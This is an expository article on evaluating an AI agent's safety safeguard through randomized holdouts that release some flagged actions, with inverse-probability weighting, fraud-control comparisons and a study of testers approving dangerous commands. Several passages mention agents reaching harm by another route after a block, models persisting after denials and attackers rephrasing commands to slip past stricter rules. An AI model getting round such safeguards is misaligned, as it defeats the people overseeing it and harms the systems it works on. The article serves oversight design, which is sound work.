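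This is close to a holdout's comparison of a release with a block. Chen fixes the default in advance so that the operator can't choose the one that minimizes the toll.

Chen's main measure of risk is (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)], where L is the loss and a larger γ gives more weight to large losses. A 10% chance of losing $500 has an average loss of $50, but with γ at 0.005 per dollar, its risk by this measure is $150. If the safe default carries no risk, the toll is also $150.

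The agent starts with a budget and may act only if a cautious estimate of the action's toll fits within what remains. A budget of $1,000 would cover six such actions. At the seventh, the system would block the action, use the safe default or ask a person. Chen proves that the tolls stay within the budget as long as none of the estimates is too low. However, the guarantee covers only estimated risk, so actual losses can exceed the budget. If six actions each lost $500, the total loss would be $3,000. A holdout would therefore still need its own caps.

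Chen also shows how to stop an agent from lowering its toll by splitting a large action into smaller ones. Suppose the toll on a total exposure of E dollars is E²/1,000 dollars. A single $500 refund incurs a $250 toll, but ten $50 refunds would incur only $25 in total if the system priced each one as though it were the first. Chen charges each refund the amount it adds to the toll on the running total, so the ten together also incur $250.

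*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), a companion paper, sorts actions into seven classes by whether they move money, destroy data or bind a third party. Actions that bind a third party go to a person, because Chen holds that no budget can price an obligation the agent can't reverse alone. The dollar limit that separates small payments from large ones is fixed, so a bigger budget doesn't reclassify a large refund as small.

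Chen then had three language models propose changes to a working database. With a low budget, the system prevented losses with all three, but some models proposed more actions than others after a denial. An insurer might therefore charge more for a persistent model, which would also get more of its actions through in a holdout with fresh draws.

The proposal depends on estimates of what each action would do if it ran, and a blocking system's records lack this information. Chen suggests getting these estimates from simulations, causal models or past logs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses the related problem of turning agents' observed behaviour into the loss figures that insurance contracts need. A holdout could supply some of those figures, but only for the small, reversible losses it allows.

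### Losses that money cannot make good

Money can pay for an engineer's time, a refund or a restored file, but it can't fully make up for lost privacy or an injury, so a $500 cap is meaningless for such harms. The operator should exclude any action that could plausibly expose personal data or affect a system someone's safety depends on, however cheap the technical repair.

Loss of trust is harder to exclude, because any release could cause it. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that his team can see that auto mode "blocks at the right time", which gives them the confidence to move quickly. A developer may lose that confidence if a command that the safeguard flagged and then let through destroys an afternoon's work, even after the company pays for the lost time.

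The operator can count how many people leave the holdout or turn off the safeguard, and stop the holdout if the number rises sharply. Someone who turns off the safeguard loses its protection against every dangerous command, including those the holdout would never have released. The resulting harm could cost far more than $500 and would not appear in the log of releases.

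## Calculating prevented harm from the released actions

After the month of releases and the observation period, the operator knows what happened after 265 of the 4,000 flagged actions and has to estimate what the other 3,735 would have done. Suppose damage followed 68 of the releases. Applying that share, about 26%, to all 4,000 would give roughly 1,030 harmful actions. This estimate is too low because the operator released one in ten of the low-scoring actions but only one in 100 of the high-scoring ones, which are more often harmful.

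Weighting each release by one divided by its release probability, as Stripe did, corrects for this. Statisticians call the method inverse-probability weighting.

| Score band | Flagged | Released | Harmful releases | Weight | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 60 | 24 | 25 | 600 |
| High | 500 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 4,000 | 265 | 68 | | 1,400 |

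By this estimate, 1,400 of the flagged actions would have caused harm if the operator had blocked nothing.

### Why the weights are right on average

Number the flagged actions from 1 to N. For action i, let yᵢ be 1 if it would cause harm when it runs and 0 if it would not. Let pᵢ be its release probability, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the random draw releases it and 0 if the action stays blocked. The operator wants to know the total T = Σ yᵢ, and estimates it with

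T̂ = Σ Rᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ.

Blocked actions have Rᵢ = 0 and drop out, so the formula never needs the outcomes that nobody saw. Only the draw is random. Because Rᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, its average value is pᵢ, and the average of the estimate over all possible draws is

E[T̂] = Σ pᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ = Σ yᵢ = T.

Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased. For example, a harmful action in the low band has a 10% chance of adding 10 to the estimate and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average.

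The method comes from survey research, where some people are more likely than others to be sampled. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943. Horvitz and Thompson formalized it in 1952, and the estimate is named after them.

The proof requires every flagged action to have a known release probability above zero. It also assumes that an action's outcome doesn't depend on which other actions the draw releases. The estimate would be right on average even if the safeguard's risk scores were worthless, though the estimate for any single month could be far off.

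### Five releases supply most of the uncertainty

If the draws are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(T̂) = Σ yᵢ² (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ.

The operator knows yᵢ only for released actions, so it estimates this sum by weighting again, which means adding up yᵢ² (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ² over the releases:

- low band: 40 × 0.90 / 0.10² = 3,600
- middle band: 24 × 0.96 / 0.04² = 14,400
- high band: 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600.

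The total variance is 57,600, so the standard error is its square root, 240. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 930 to 1,870. The high band accounts for 69% of the variance, though it had only five releases. If one more high-band action had run and done damage, the estimate would have been 1,500.

Extra releases therefore reduce the standard error most in the high band. Doubling that band's release probability to 2% would add about five releases and cut the standard error to about 194, while adding five releases in the low band would leave it at about 240. Running the holdout for a year at the original probabilities would reduce the standard error from 17% of the estimate to about 5%.

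An operator that cared only about precision would release more actions where harm is more likely. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how to set the probabilities with which a recommendation system tries different items, so that later estimates from its records are as accurate as possible. When the goal is to estimate a system's value, their best design weights items in proportion to the square root of their expected payoff. Applying the same rule to the chance of harm in the three bands would release about 103, 110 and 52 actions. The standard error would fall to 136 with the same 265 releases, but about 106 of them would do damage instead of 68.

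### Subtracting the harm that blocking did not stop

Prevented harm also depends on what happens after a block. Suppose the operator checked a random sample of blocked sessions and found that 3% in every band still ended in harm because the agent found another route. If the safeguard had blocked all 4,000 actions, about 120 would have ended that way. The estimate of prevented harm is then 1,400 − 120 = 1,280, or about one harm for every three blocks.

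This subtraction also removes damage unrelated to the flagged action. An agent may break something later in a session whether or not the operator released the earlier command, and these accidents raise the count in both groups. If the operator checked 400 blocked sessions and found 12 harmful, the sampling error in the estimate of 120 would be about 34. Including it raises the overall standard error only from 240 to about 242, so checking more blocked sessions would hardly reduce it.

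The figure of 1,280 is for the safeguard under its normal rule. During the holdout, the safeguard prevented about 1,220 harmful actions, because 68 others ran that it would normally have stopped.

To measure money instead of incidents, the operator replaces yᵢ with the loss that followed the release. Suppose harmful actions cost $100 each in the low band, $200 in the middle and $400 in the high. The estimated loss without blocking is

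$4,000 × 10 + $4,800 × 25 + $1,600 × 100 = $320,000.

If the 120 harms that follow blocks cost $150 each, the safeguard prevents about $302,000 of losses a month. The released actions did $10,400 of damage. The operator can also subtract the cost of blocking harmless actions. About 2,600 of the flagged actions were harmless, and at $5 of lost time each, blocking them costs $13,000.

The money estimate is less certain than the count, with a standard error of about $83,000, or 26%. The high band now accounts for 91% of the variance, because its actions have both the largest weights and the largest losses. Variation in losses within a band would add to the error.

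### Getting more from the same releases

Analysts have several ways to reduce the error without releasing anything more. The table applies them to the count of 1,400.

| Method | Approximate standard error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 240 | Unstable when weights are large |
| Self-normalized weighting | 173 | A small bias in small samples |
| Best single baseline | 160 | The analyst has to estimate the baseline |
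| Doubly robust, with accurate predictions for each band | 139 | Needs a prediction for every action |
| Weights clipped at 25 | 143 | Expected estimate is 300 too low |

Part of the error in plain weighting comes from chance variation in how many actions the draw releases. If it had released eight high-band actions and six had been harmful, the plain estimate would have risen to 1,600, even though the share of harmful actions in that band had fallen from 80% to 75%. A self-normalized estimate divides by the total weight actually released:

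T̂ = N × (Σ Rᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ) / (Σ Rᵢ / pᵢ).

In the original example, the weights add up to exactly 4,000, so the result is still 1,400. With eight high-band releases, the weights add up to 4,300, and the estimate is about 1,490 instead of 1,600. The denominator is also random, so the estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the number of releases grows.

Another approach starts from a guess β for every action's chance of harm and uses the releases only to correct it:

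T̂ = Nβ + Σ Rᵢ (yᵢ − β) / pᵢ.

Any β fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and a good one makes the corrections smaller. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, self-normalizing is equivalent to setting β to the overall average, here 0.35. The best β is usually different. In this example it is about 0.56, because the actions with the largest weights are also the most often harmful. Estimating β from the same releases introduces a small bias, which the analyst can remove by estimating β on one part of the data and applying it to another. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization a convenient default for very small samples, which probably include a high band with five releases.

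A single baseline ignores what the operator knows about each action. The doubly robust estimate replaces β with a separate prediction mᵢ:

T̂ = Σ mᵢ + Σ Rᵢ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ.

Suppose a model built before the holdout predicts harm in 20% of low-band actions, 40% of middle-band actions and 60% of high-band actions. Its predictions add up to 1,300 harmful actions. It predicts three harmful actions among the five high-band releases, but four are harmful, so the correction adds one action with a weight of 100 and the estimate returns to 1,400. The standard error is about 146, only slightly larger than with accurate predictions. Someone relying on the model alone would report 1,300 and could not detect the error.

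*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) showed that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average product of two errors, one in the predicted outcomes and one in the assumed probabilities, so the bias is zero if either error is zero. An operator that sets its own release probabilities knows them exactly, so a bad prediction model can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. In tests on nine public datasets, plain weighting and the doubly robust estimate were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimate varied less. The prediction model alone had a much larger bias.

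A model trained only on actions that the safeguard allowed will probably underestimate the harm that flagged actions would cause. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, by Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, studies models trained only on cases where nobody intervened. Such a model underestimates risk when people intervene more often in risky cases because of information the model doesn't have. In the paper's simulations, the model's errors were largest on the riskiest cases. The flagged actions are the riskiest cases here, so the model's predictions for them are the least accurate and most need correcting with data from the released actions.

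### Clipping large weights

Clipping limits how much any one release can count. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, suggest raising every probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 4%, the largest weight in the example is 25. The four harmful high-band releases then represent 100 actions instead of 400, and the estimate falls to 1,100. Its standard error is only 143, but it is 300 too low on average, which makes it worse than the unclipped estimate. Clipping makes more sense when a few very large weights belong to actions that account for little of the total.

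Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, discard releases with excessive weights and then calculate how wrong the result could be. Without the high band, the operator estimates 1,000 harmful actions with a standard error of 134. The 500 discarded actions could add between zero and 500. The operator can therefore report the sampling error and the range for the discarded actions separately. If the sampling error is larger, the operator should collect more data in the same way. If the range is larger, as it is likely to become after a few months, more data of the same kind won't help, and the operator has to raise the release probability for that band or accept the uncertainty.

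### Checking the error with a bootstrap

Manapat recommended estimating the margin of error with a bootstrap, which needs no variance formula. The analyst draws 4,000 records at random, with replacement, from the 4,000 in the log and recalculates the estimate. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results approximates the sampling error. In the running example, the spread would be about 242, close to the 240 from the formula. The method works equally well for complicated quantities such as recall.

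A bootstrap can only reuse outcomes that are already in the log. If 80% of high-band actions are harmful, there is about a one in three chance that all five released ones will be. Resampling those five would then give the same answer every time, which would wrongly suggest that there was no uncertainty. When Li and colleagues tested a bootstrap on about 15 million page views of search data, the results closely followed the bell curve that standard confidence intervals assume. With only five released actions in the high band, an exact calculation for small samples is safer. Four harmful actions out of five are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%, or between about 142 and 497 harmful actions out of 500.

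### Testing a new threshold on an old log

An operator can use the same log to estimate the harm that a different rule would have let through, by adding up yᵢ / pᵢ for every action that ran and that the new rule would also allow. Actions that the safeguard always allowed have a probability of 1, so their yᵢ is added unchanged.

Manapat illustrated this with four charges that went through. A legitimate charge and a fraudulent one scored below 50, and each had a weight of 1. The other two scored above 50, and the legitimate one had a weight of 4 and the fraudulent one a weight of 5. Blocking charges that score above 50 gives a precision of 5/9, or 56%, and a recall of 5/6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 lets through the legitimate charge with a weight of 4, so precision rises to 100% and recall stays the same. Lowering it to 40 blocks all the fraud with a precision of 60%.

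In the agent example, the operator could raise its threshold to let the whole low band run. About 400 more harmful actions would go ahead, with a standard error of 60. Of the 2,000 actions in that band, about 60 would have ended in harm even after a block, so prevented harm would fall by 340, from 1,280 to 940. The operator would lose $40,000, but it would avoid $9,000 of harm that now follows blocks and save $8,000 by no longer blocking 1,600 harmless actions. Since the change would cost about $23,000 a month overall, the operator should keep the threshold where it is.

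Lowering the threshold is harder to evaluate. Actions just below the threshold have always run, so the operator knows what they did but not what agents would do if they were blocked. The operator would have to assume that the new blocks would work as well as the existing ones, or randomly block a few of these actions to find out.

The answers also assume that nobody would have reacted to the change. Bottou and colleagues explicitly limited their questions about advertising to what would have happened if users and advertisers had not responded. An agent, and especially an attacker, might phrase commands differently under a stricter rule.

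### From news and advertising to fraud

Technology companies developed these methods to compare ways of choosing what to show people. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used visits to Yahoo's front page in which the site had chosen an article at random. To test a new algorithm, they kept only the logged visits in which it would have chosen the article that the visitor actually saw. The share of those visits that led to a click estimates the click rate the algorithm would have achieved. With 20 articles to choose from, this method uses only about one visit in 20.

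At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Bottou and colleagues randomized the threshold for a decision instead of the decision itself. Bing displays an advertisement prominently only if its score exceeds a minimum. For a share of traffic, the researchers multiplied that minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million result pages in five weeks and weighted the data to estimate the effects of other minimums. To check the method, they ran a separate group of the same size with the minimum lowered by about 18%, and the measurements closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. Manapat said Stripe adapted its method from a paper on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook, probably the one by Bottou and colleagues.

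In 2014, Li and colleagues tested the approach on spelling correction in a search engine. The system always searched for the best correction of a query and included others at random, with probabilities between 10% and 90%. On each day of a week, the weighted estimate of another version's performance was close to the measured value. A simple average that ignored the probabilities was much further off, for the same reason that the 26% in the agent example is misleading. The researchers then used the log to choose a new model, which beat the existing one in a two-week live test.

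These successes show that the calculation works when its conditions hold. The search study had millions of observations and no probability below 10%, whereas the agent holdout has 265 releases and a 1% release probability in its most important band. An operator should therefore expect the holdout's estimate to be unbiased but much less precise.

### Actions that had no chance of release

The operator has excluded wire transfers, bulk deletions and other irreversible actions from the draw, so their release probability is zero. None of them are released, and their weight would be one divided by zero. If the safeguard also blocked 1,000 excluded actions in the month, the estimate would still be 1,400, whether none or all of them were harmful.

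According to Douglas and colleagues, this error is exactly the total outcome of all the actions that the new rule might take and the old one never did. More data reduces the variance but not this bias. If 300 of the 1,000 excluded actions would have caused harm, the estimate for all flagged actions would be 300 too low every month, however long the holdout ran. The operator should therefore state that its figure of 1,280 covers only eligible actions and report the number of excluded actions beside it.

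Leaving out actions that have a tiny probability of release can make an estimate more accurate, because including them adds so much variance. Douglas and colleagues give a probability above which including an action is sure to reduce the total error. For a band with n flagged actions and a harm rate of μ, it is 1 / (μ(n + 1)). In the high band, this is 1 / (0.8 × 501), or about 0.25%. The operator's release probability of 1% is well above that, so an estimate from even five releases is better than treating the band's harm as zero.

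*Off-policy evaluation* means judging one decision rule from records made under another. Researchers have recently been looking for ways to do this for actions that a system never tried. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes "deficient" actions, which have no chance of selection in some situations, from new actions, which don't appear in the log. If an operator releases branch deletions in test repositories but never in production, branch deletion is a deficient action. The operator could use the test results to predict the effect in production if it had reason to think the two environments were alike. A wire transfer that stays blocked everywhere is like a new action, and methods designed for deficient actions can't evaluate it.

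A safeguard without a holdout is even harder to evaluate because none of its decisions are random. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) examines systems that always make the same choice in the same situation and finds that existing estimates have severe bias. One response it describes is to borrow records from places where decisions were different, such as other countries or hospitals. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies this approach to rules without randomness and to new actions.

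The equivalent for agents would be data from companies that run the same agent without the safeguard. Those companies may have better backups, more careful users or less valuable systems, and weighting by release probability can't correct for these differences. The borrowed figure would depend on an assumption the operator can't test with its own log, so the operator should not add it to the 1,280 as if both were equally reliable.

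### How a faulty estimate shows itself

Stripe tracked its models' precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and at first the figures jumped sharply from one day to the next. Manapat traced the jumps to charges that each had a one in 10,000 chance of release. When such a charge was released, it entered the calculation with a weight of 10,000, enough to shift the result by itself. The result jumped again when the charge left the window 90 days later. An operator that sees two opposite jumps exactly one window apart should check for a single heavily weighted release before looking for a change in its agents. Publishing the largest weight alongside each estimate makes such a release easy to spot.

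Dependent draws are harder to notice because they leave the estimate unbiased and only make the stated error too small. If one draw decides whether to release ten similar sessions on the same system, and all ten would have the same outcome, the true standard error is about 760, not 240. The analyst can detect this by running the bootstrap twice, once resampling single actions and once resampling whole groups that shared a draw. If the second run gives a wider spread, the operator should report that spread. Even with independent draws, the operator can learn little about next month from 20 harmful releases caused by the same broken script, because someone may have fixed the script by then.

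Late discoveries make the safeguard look less useful than it is, because the estimate omits harm until someone discovers it. If a fifth of the harm is still undiscovered, the estimate will be 1,120 instead of 1,400. A sign of this problem is that the total for the same month keeps rising each time someone recalculates it. An analyst who compares a recent month with an older one may wrongly conclude that agents have become safer, so both months need the same observation period. A harmful high-band release discovered on the last day of that period still adds 100 to the estimate.

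Wrongly recorded probabilities can distort the estimate more than any of these problems. Suppose a software error gives high-band actions a 2% chance of release but records the chance as 1%. About ten actions run, eight do damage, and each of those eight counts as 100 damaging actions, so the band's estimate doubles to 800. Li and colleagues call checking these probabilities one of the most critical steps, and they found problems this way in earlier versions of their data. Their simplest test compares the number of releases with the number expected. Ten or more releases when five are expected would happen by chance in about 3% of months, so one such month is only a warning. Over three months, 30 or more releases when 15 are expected would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

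Their other test uses every record. It assigns 1/p to each released action and 1/(1 − p) to each blocked one, and the average should be close to 2. In the running example the average is exactly 2, and with the faulty high band it would be about 2.12. Neither test catches every error, but the log contains each random number, so the operator can also repeat every draw and check that the safeguard did what the recorded probability required.

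Harm that spreads between sessions breaks the assumption that each outcome depends only on its own draw. Suppose every harmful release also corrupts a shared file and causes damage in one blocked session. The 68 harmful releases would then raise the number of harmful blocked sessions from about 112 to 180. The operator would see harm in 4.8% of blocked sessions instead of 3%, and its estimate of prevented harm would fall to about 1,210. But without any blocking, all 1,400 harmful actions would have spread damage in the same way, so the safeguard would have prevented about 2,680 harms.

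A sign that harm is spreading from released actions is that blocked sessions go wrong more often on systems where the draw has recently released something. Drawing once for a whole repository or team keeps most of the spread within the group, but it leaves far fewer independent draws and a larger error. Zhao analyses the alternative of weighting each unit by the chance of everything it was exposed to, including what happened to its neighbours. One of the examples is a field experiment in which Chinese rice farmers heard about a new insurance product through friends. The method requires a correct map of who can affect whom. The farmers named their friends to the researchers, but an operator would have to work out which sessions share files, services and credentials.

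## Randomizing a milder response instead of a release

A pass-through holdout measures prevented harm only for actions that the operator is willing to let run unguarded. For other flagged actions, the operator can give a random share a milder response than blocking, such as human review, user confirmation, a delay, or an extra check. Fewer harmful actions then run than if that share were released outright, but comparing it with the blocked actions measures only part of the harm that blocking prevents.

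### What a block-or-ask comparison measures

Suppose the draw determines whether the system blocks a flagged action or asks the user about it. Write Y(ask) for all the harm that follows if the system asks, whatever the user answers. Then

Y(run) − Y(block) = [Y(run) − Y(ask)] + [Y(ask) − Y(block)].

The experiment estimates Y(ask) − Y(block), the gain from blocking instead of asking. It can't estimate Y(run) − Y(ask), the harm that asking alone would prevent, because no flagged action runs without the system asking first.

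How much blocking an action improves on asking the user depends heavily on what the prompt tells them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent in test scenarios. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent had built the attached file from raw invoice rows. With a conventional prompt that described only the next step, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. When the prompt also explained how earlier steps bore on the action, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe actions and 85.8% of the legitimate ones.

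In the running example, 1,400 of the 4,000 flagged actions would cause harm if they ran, and 3% of blocked sessions end in harm anyway. If users behaved like those volunteers, the same safeguard would give three very different results.

| Blocking compared with | Harms under the alternative | Harms under blocking | Gain from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting every action run | 1,400 | 120 | 1,280 |
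| Asking with a conventional prompt | 795 | 120 | 675 |
| Asking with the more informative prompt | 381 | 120 | 261 |

An operator that reported 261 as the harm its safeguard prevents would understate that harm by about a thousand. But 261 is a valid lower limit if asking never does more harm than letting the action run.

The analyst must count every action in the asked group, including those the user refused, because users choose which actions to approve. Dividing the gain by the number approved gives the average harm that blocking prevents among actions users would allow. With the conventional prompt, this is 675 / 3,150 (approximately), or 0.21 per action. The average for all flagged actions is higher, at 0.32, because users are more likely to refuse harmful actions. This calculation assumes that an agent reacts to a user's refusal as it would to an automatic block.

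The other milder responses have the same limitation.

| Response to a random share of flagged actions | What a comparison with blocking estimates | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer decides | Extra harm from actions the reviewer approves | What the rejected actions would have done |
| The user confirms or refuses | Extra harm from actions the user approves | What the refused actions would have done |
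| The action runs later unless someone cancels it | Extra harm that remains despite the delay | How much harm the delay prevented |
| The action runs if it passes an extra check | Extra harm that the check misses | What the actions that failed would have done |

A milder response can still make the estimate more precise, because the operator can use it on more actions without letting more harmful ones run. In the running example, releasing 1% of the 500 highest-scoring actions let four harmful ones run. Using the more informative prompt on 4% of them would also let about four run, but each sampled action would represent 25 flagged ones instead of 100.

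Measuring the benefit of asking users to reconsider, compared with doing nothing, requires a control group that is not asked. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial of this kind on Twitter with 219,052 users. When a model judged a reply offensive, half the users saw a prompt to review it, while the other half could post it as usual. The prompted group cancelled 9% of the prompted replies and revised 22%, but sent only 6.4% fewer offensive replies overall than the control group. Users saw at most two prompts a day, and revised replies could still be offensive, so counting cancellations and revisions would have been a poor way to measure the effect.

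### Deliveroo's tests of an extra check

The food delivery company Deliveroo uses machine-learning models and staff-written rules to select suspicious orders for 3D Secure, an identity check by the card's bank. Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* describes large randomized tests of the staff-written rules in the last quarter of 2022. For each rule it tested, the company divided users into a control group, which was still subject to the rule, and an experimental group, which was exempt. It started with the rules that affected the most orders.

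Deliveroo judged each exemption by

net benefit = additional operating profit + 3D Secure fees saved − additional chargeback costs − additional compensation costs.

Suppose exempting 10,000 orders from a rule leads to 300 more completed orders, each worth £4 in profit, and saves £500 in fees, but adds £900 in chargebacks and £100 in compensation. The net benefit of the exemption is £700, so Deliveroo would drop the rule even though it prevents some fraud.

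The tests showed that many rules cost more than they saved. Changing them cut the share of orders Deliveroo sent to 3D Secure by nearly 40%. Deliveroo says this did not increase anyone's fraud risk, but it gives no fraud figures for individual rules.

An exempt order could still face the check, because a model, another rule or the customer's bank might require it. Each test therefore measured what one rule added to the rest of the system. If two rules catch the same fraud, removing either one alone lets no more fraud through, so both look useless. A company that then removed both would let that fraud through. An operator that tests an agent's overlapping safeguards one at a time could make the same mistake.

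Deliveroo compared an extra check with no check, so its design is closer to a release than to a milder response. For an agent, the safer version would keep blocking actions in the control group and, in the experimental group, require an extra check such as a dry run or proof of a working backup.

Uber (2024) describes a change in its fraud controls that would suit such a comparison. The company used to decline rides, and sometimes ban the user, when it strongly suspected that a card was stolen. It now lets some of these users prove that they own the card by reading two small, random charges from their bank statement. Uber expects challenged users to commit less fraud than a control group. That is reasonable if the control group can ride without a challenge, but challenged users would probably commit more fraud than users whose rides Uber declines outright. Comparing challenged users with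 declined users would show how much fraud passes the check and how many genuine customers it lets back in. Uber reports no results for either comparison.

### Delaying an action

A delay prevents harm only if someone uses the time to intervene. If a command to delete a shared branch waits an hour and the system notifies the branch's owner, the owner can object. If nobody hears about it, the deletion does the same damage an hour later. The operator should therefore record whom the system notified and whether they responded.

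Comparing delayed actions with blocked ones measures the harm that remains after the delay. Measuring the benefit of the delay itself would require letting some actions run immediately. Meta's enforcement holdout delays the safeguard rather than the action.

Delays also harm legitimate users. In October 2024, Money Wellness' *Banks given 3 extra days to delay payments in fraud crackdown* reported that UK banks would gain the power to hold suspicious payments for up to four working days. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand customer whose bank delayed a $500,000 payment for gold. He complained that the exchange rate moved during the delay, making the gold more expensive. The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to check, but an analyst would still have to count the customer's loss as a cost of the delay.

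Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested ways to interrupt a payment in a simulated bank app. Each participant received three payment requests, one of them fraudulent. With a typical app, 22% of participants paid the fraudster, and participants completed 57% of the legitimate payments. A redesigned app showed warnings mainly for risky payments and added buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank. With this app, 4% paid the fraudster, and participants completed 50% of the legitimate payments. Warnings that stressed the possible loss had a much smaller effect, which had worn off by the third payment. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of postponing, because participants received the buttons together. Akesson and colleagues used a simulation partly because fraud is so rare that a live test might need many millions of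 payments.

### Random audits of automated decisions

Random selection can also determine which decisions a person investigates. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes this for companies that approve low-scoring payments automatically, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to analysts. Every payment has the same known chance of being audited to establish whether it is fraudulent, so the audited payments represent all payments, not just the suspicious ones.

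In each period, the system uses only mature audits, meaning those whose results have had time to arrive. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the error rate and adds an allowance for how much the rate may have changed since the audits. The company may automate the action only if the total is within a limit it set in advance. The system picks the widest range of scores that qualifies, and analysts handle everything else.

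On one day in Deng's tests, for example, the system had 6,643 mature audits of low-scoring payments, and 85 of those payments were fraudulent. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% maximum, so the system could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. Analysts had to review the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones.

| Dataset | Type of transaction | Highest fraud rate allowed among automatic approvals | Automated | Needed human review |
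|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | Card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | Bitcoin transfers | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automated decisions. On IEEE-CIS, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced the share of payments that needed review from 27.0% to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more automation. At a 30% audit rate, the share rose to 37.6% because of the audits themselves.

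Deng simulated the audits and the delays on public datasets that already contained the outcomes, so no analyst investigated anything. Nearly all the automated decisions were approvals. Automatic blocking qualified on only one dataset, Elliptic++, where the evidence showed that no more than 5% of blocked transfers would be legitimate. Auditing a blocked payment would also be harder on a live system, because no dispute would confirm the analyst's opinion.

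The automation rates depend on the assumption that fraud does not change between the audits and the decision. Deng proves that some assumption about change is necessary, because past audits alone cannot certify current risk. Suppose a company uses its records to approve a group of today's payments before their outcomes are known. The same scores, audits and known outcomes could exist in a world where none of the approved payments is fraudulent and in a world where all of them are. The company would make the same decision in both worlds, but its error rate would be 0% in the first and 100% in the second. No calculation from those records alone can therefore guarantee an error rate below 100%.

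Ruling out even an unlikely jump, such as every payment turning fraudulent overnight, requires an assumption about how fast fraud can change. In Deng's framework, the company has to state this assumption before it sees the audit errors. On the day described above, the audits were about 15 days old on average, so allowing for the fraud rate to rise by even 0.007 percentage points a day would have ruled out that threshold. When the allowance per period was 10% of the maximum error rate, automation fell to zero on all three datasets. But in simulations, setting the allowance at half the true value led the system to authorize unsafe automation up to 61% of the time, compared with about 4% at the correct value.

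Deng's proof also applies to a pass-through holdout. An evaluator can't be certain from last month's releases how harmful this month's flagged actions would be, especially if the vendor has since replaced the agent.

An operator could audit an agent's blocked commands in the same way, by having engineers inspect a random sample of them and the systems they would have changed. With the weighting used for releases, the operator could estimate how many blocks the engineers would consider justified, but not what the commands would have done.

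### A dangerous command that never ran

To compare people with auto mode, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command that could not run. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

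| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. They also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

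This study measures detection. Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't measure how many of the actions that auto mode flags in real work are harmful, or how much damage they would do. It also doesn't measure how often the testers or auto mode would block a harmless command. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code.

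An operator that plans to ask users about flagged actions can still use this design. Before it relies on their answers, it can plant a few prompts like these, with the command disabled, to find out how many dangerous actions its users would approve.

### When asking is unsafe

If the system asks users about a harmful action, the probability that the action goes ahead is the users' approval rate for such actions. If users approved 86.4% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 1,210 of the 1,400 harmful actions in the running example would go ahead. For the earlier group of actions with an expected loss of $50,000 per release, the expected loss per question would be about $43,000. Even at the 24.2% approval rate for the better prompt, it would be about $12,000, while a mistaken block costs $5. Asking would be cheaper only if users approved fewer than about one in 10,000 of the disastrous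 actions, so these actions should stay blocked.

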